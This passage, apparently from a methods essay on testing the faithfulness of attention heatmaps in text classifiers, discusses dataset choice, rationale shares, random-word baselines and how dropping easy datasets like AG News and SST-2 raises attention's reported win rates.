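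The datasets should also differ in how much of the text bears on the label. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) reports the share of tokens that people marked as relevant in several datasets: 46% for SST, 21% for e-SNLI, 19% for HateXplain, a set of hateful and offensive posts, and 7% for detecting whether a sentence names, for example, a person or a place. SST has little need for attention, and the 46% figure fits this better than the earlier example of a sentence with one telling word. These shares are only a guide, because people's choices may differ from the model's. Kamp and colleagues also found that keeping only the marked words can raise or lower a model's confidence, depending on the model and dataset, because the surrounding words matter too.

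AG News fails the first step but is still useful as a control. If attention scores as highly faithful on a dataset that barely needs or uses it, the random-word baseline should show whether the test is just rewarding redundancy. The language models' win rates of 43% to 73% suggest that the result for news depends mostly on the model.

The Diabetes dataset does much better on the first step, though this result comes from only one run per version. The second step is also essential because the attention weights on negative cases change with the random seed. Positive and negative cases need separate results because the stable weights on positive cases would otherwise hide the arbitrary weights on negative ones.

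The third step needs different settings for such long texts. Basu and Chakraborty cut texts off at 512 tokens, which would remove almost three quarters of an average Diabetes summary. They also keep 20% of the words. If three words in a summary each reveal the diagnosis, a random fifth of the text contains at least one of them 49% of the time. Those random sets would do as well as a perfect explanation, so its win rate would be only about 51%. Keeping 1% of the words, or about 19, reduces the chance to 3%. The number of words to keep has to match the number that matter, and it is best to try several values.

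Choosing datasets this way could hide the cases that users meet. Many real classifiers sort texts by topic, and the people who use them see heatmaps whether or not the task needs attention. Removing easy datasets also makes attention look better. In Basu and Chakraborty's results, attention's mean win rate under deletion is 64.0% over all four datasets. It rises to 66.5% without AG News, and to 71.1% without AG News and SST-2.

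The objection holds for any claim that heatmaps are safe to show to users, because such a claim must also cover the easy datasets. It applies less to Wiegreffe and Pinter, who left out the news datasets to draw general lessons about attention. Reporting each dataset with its equal-weights gap serves both purposes, since readers can see how attention does on news without mistaking the result for evidence about hospital records. Someone who runs a news classifier should test its heatmaps on the articles it classifies.
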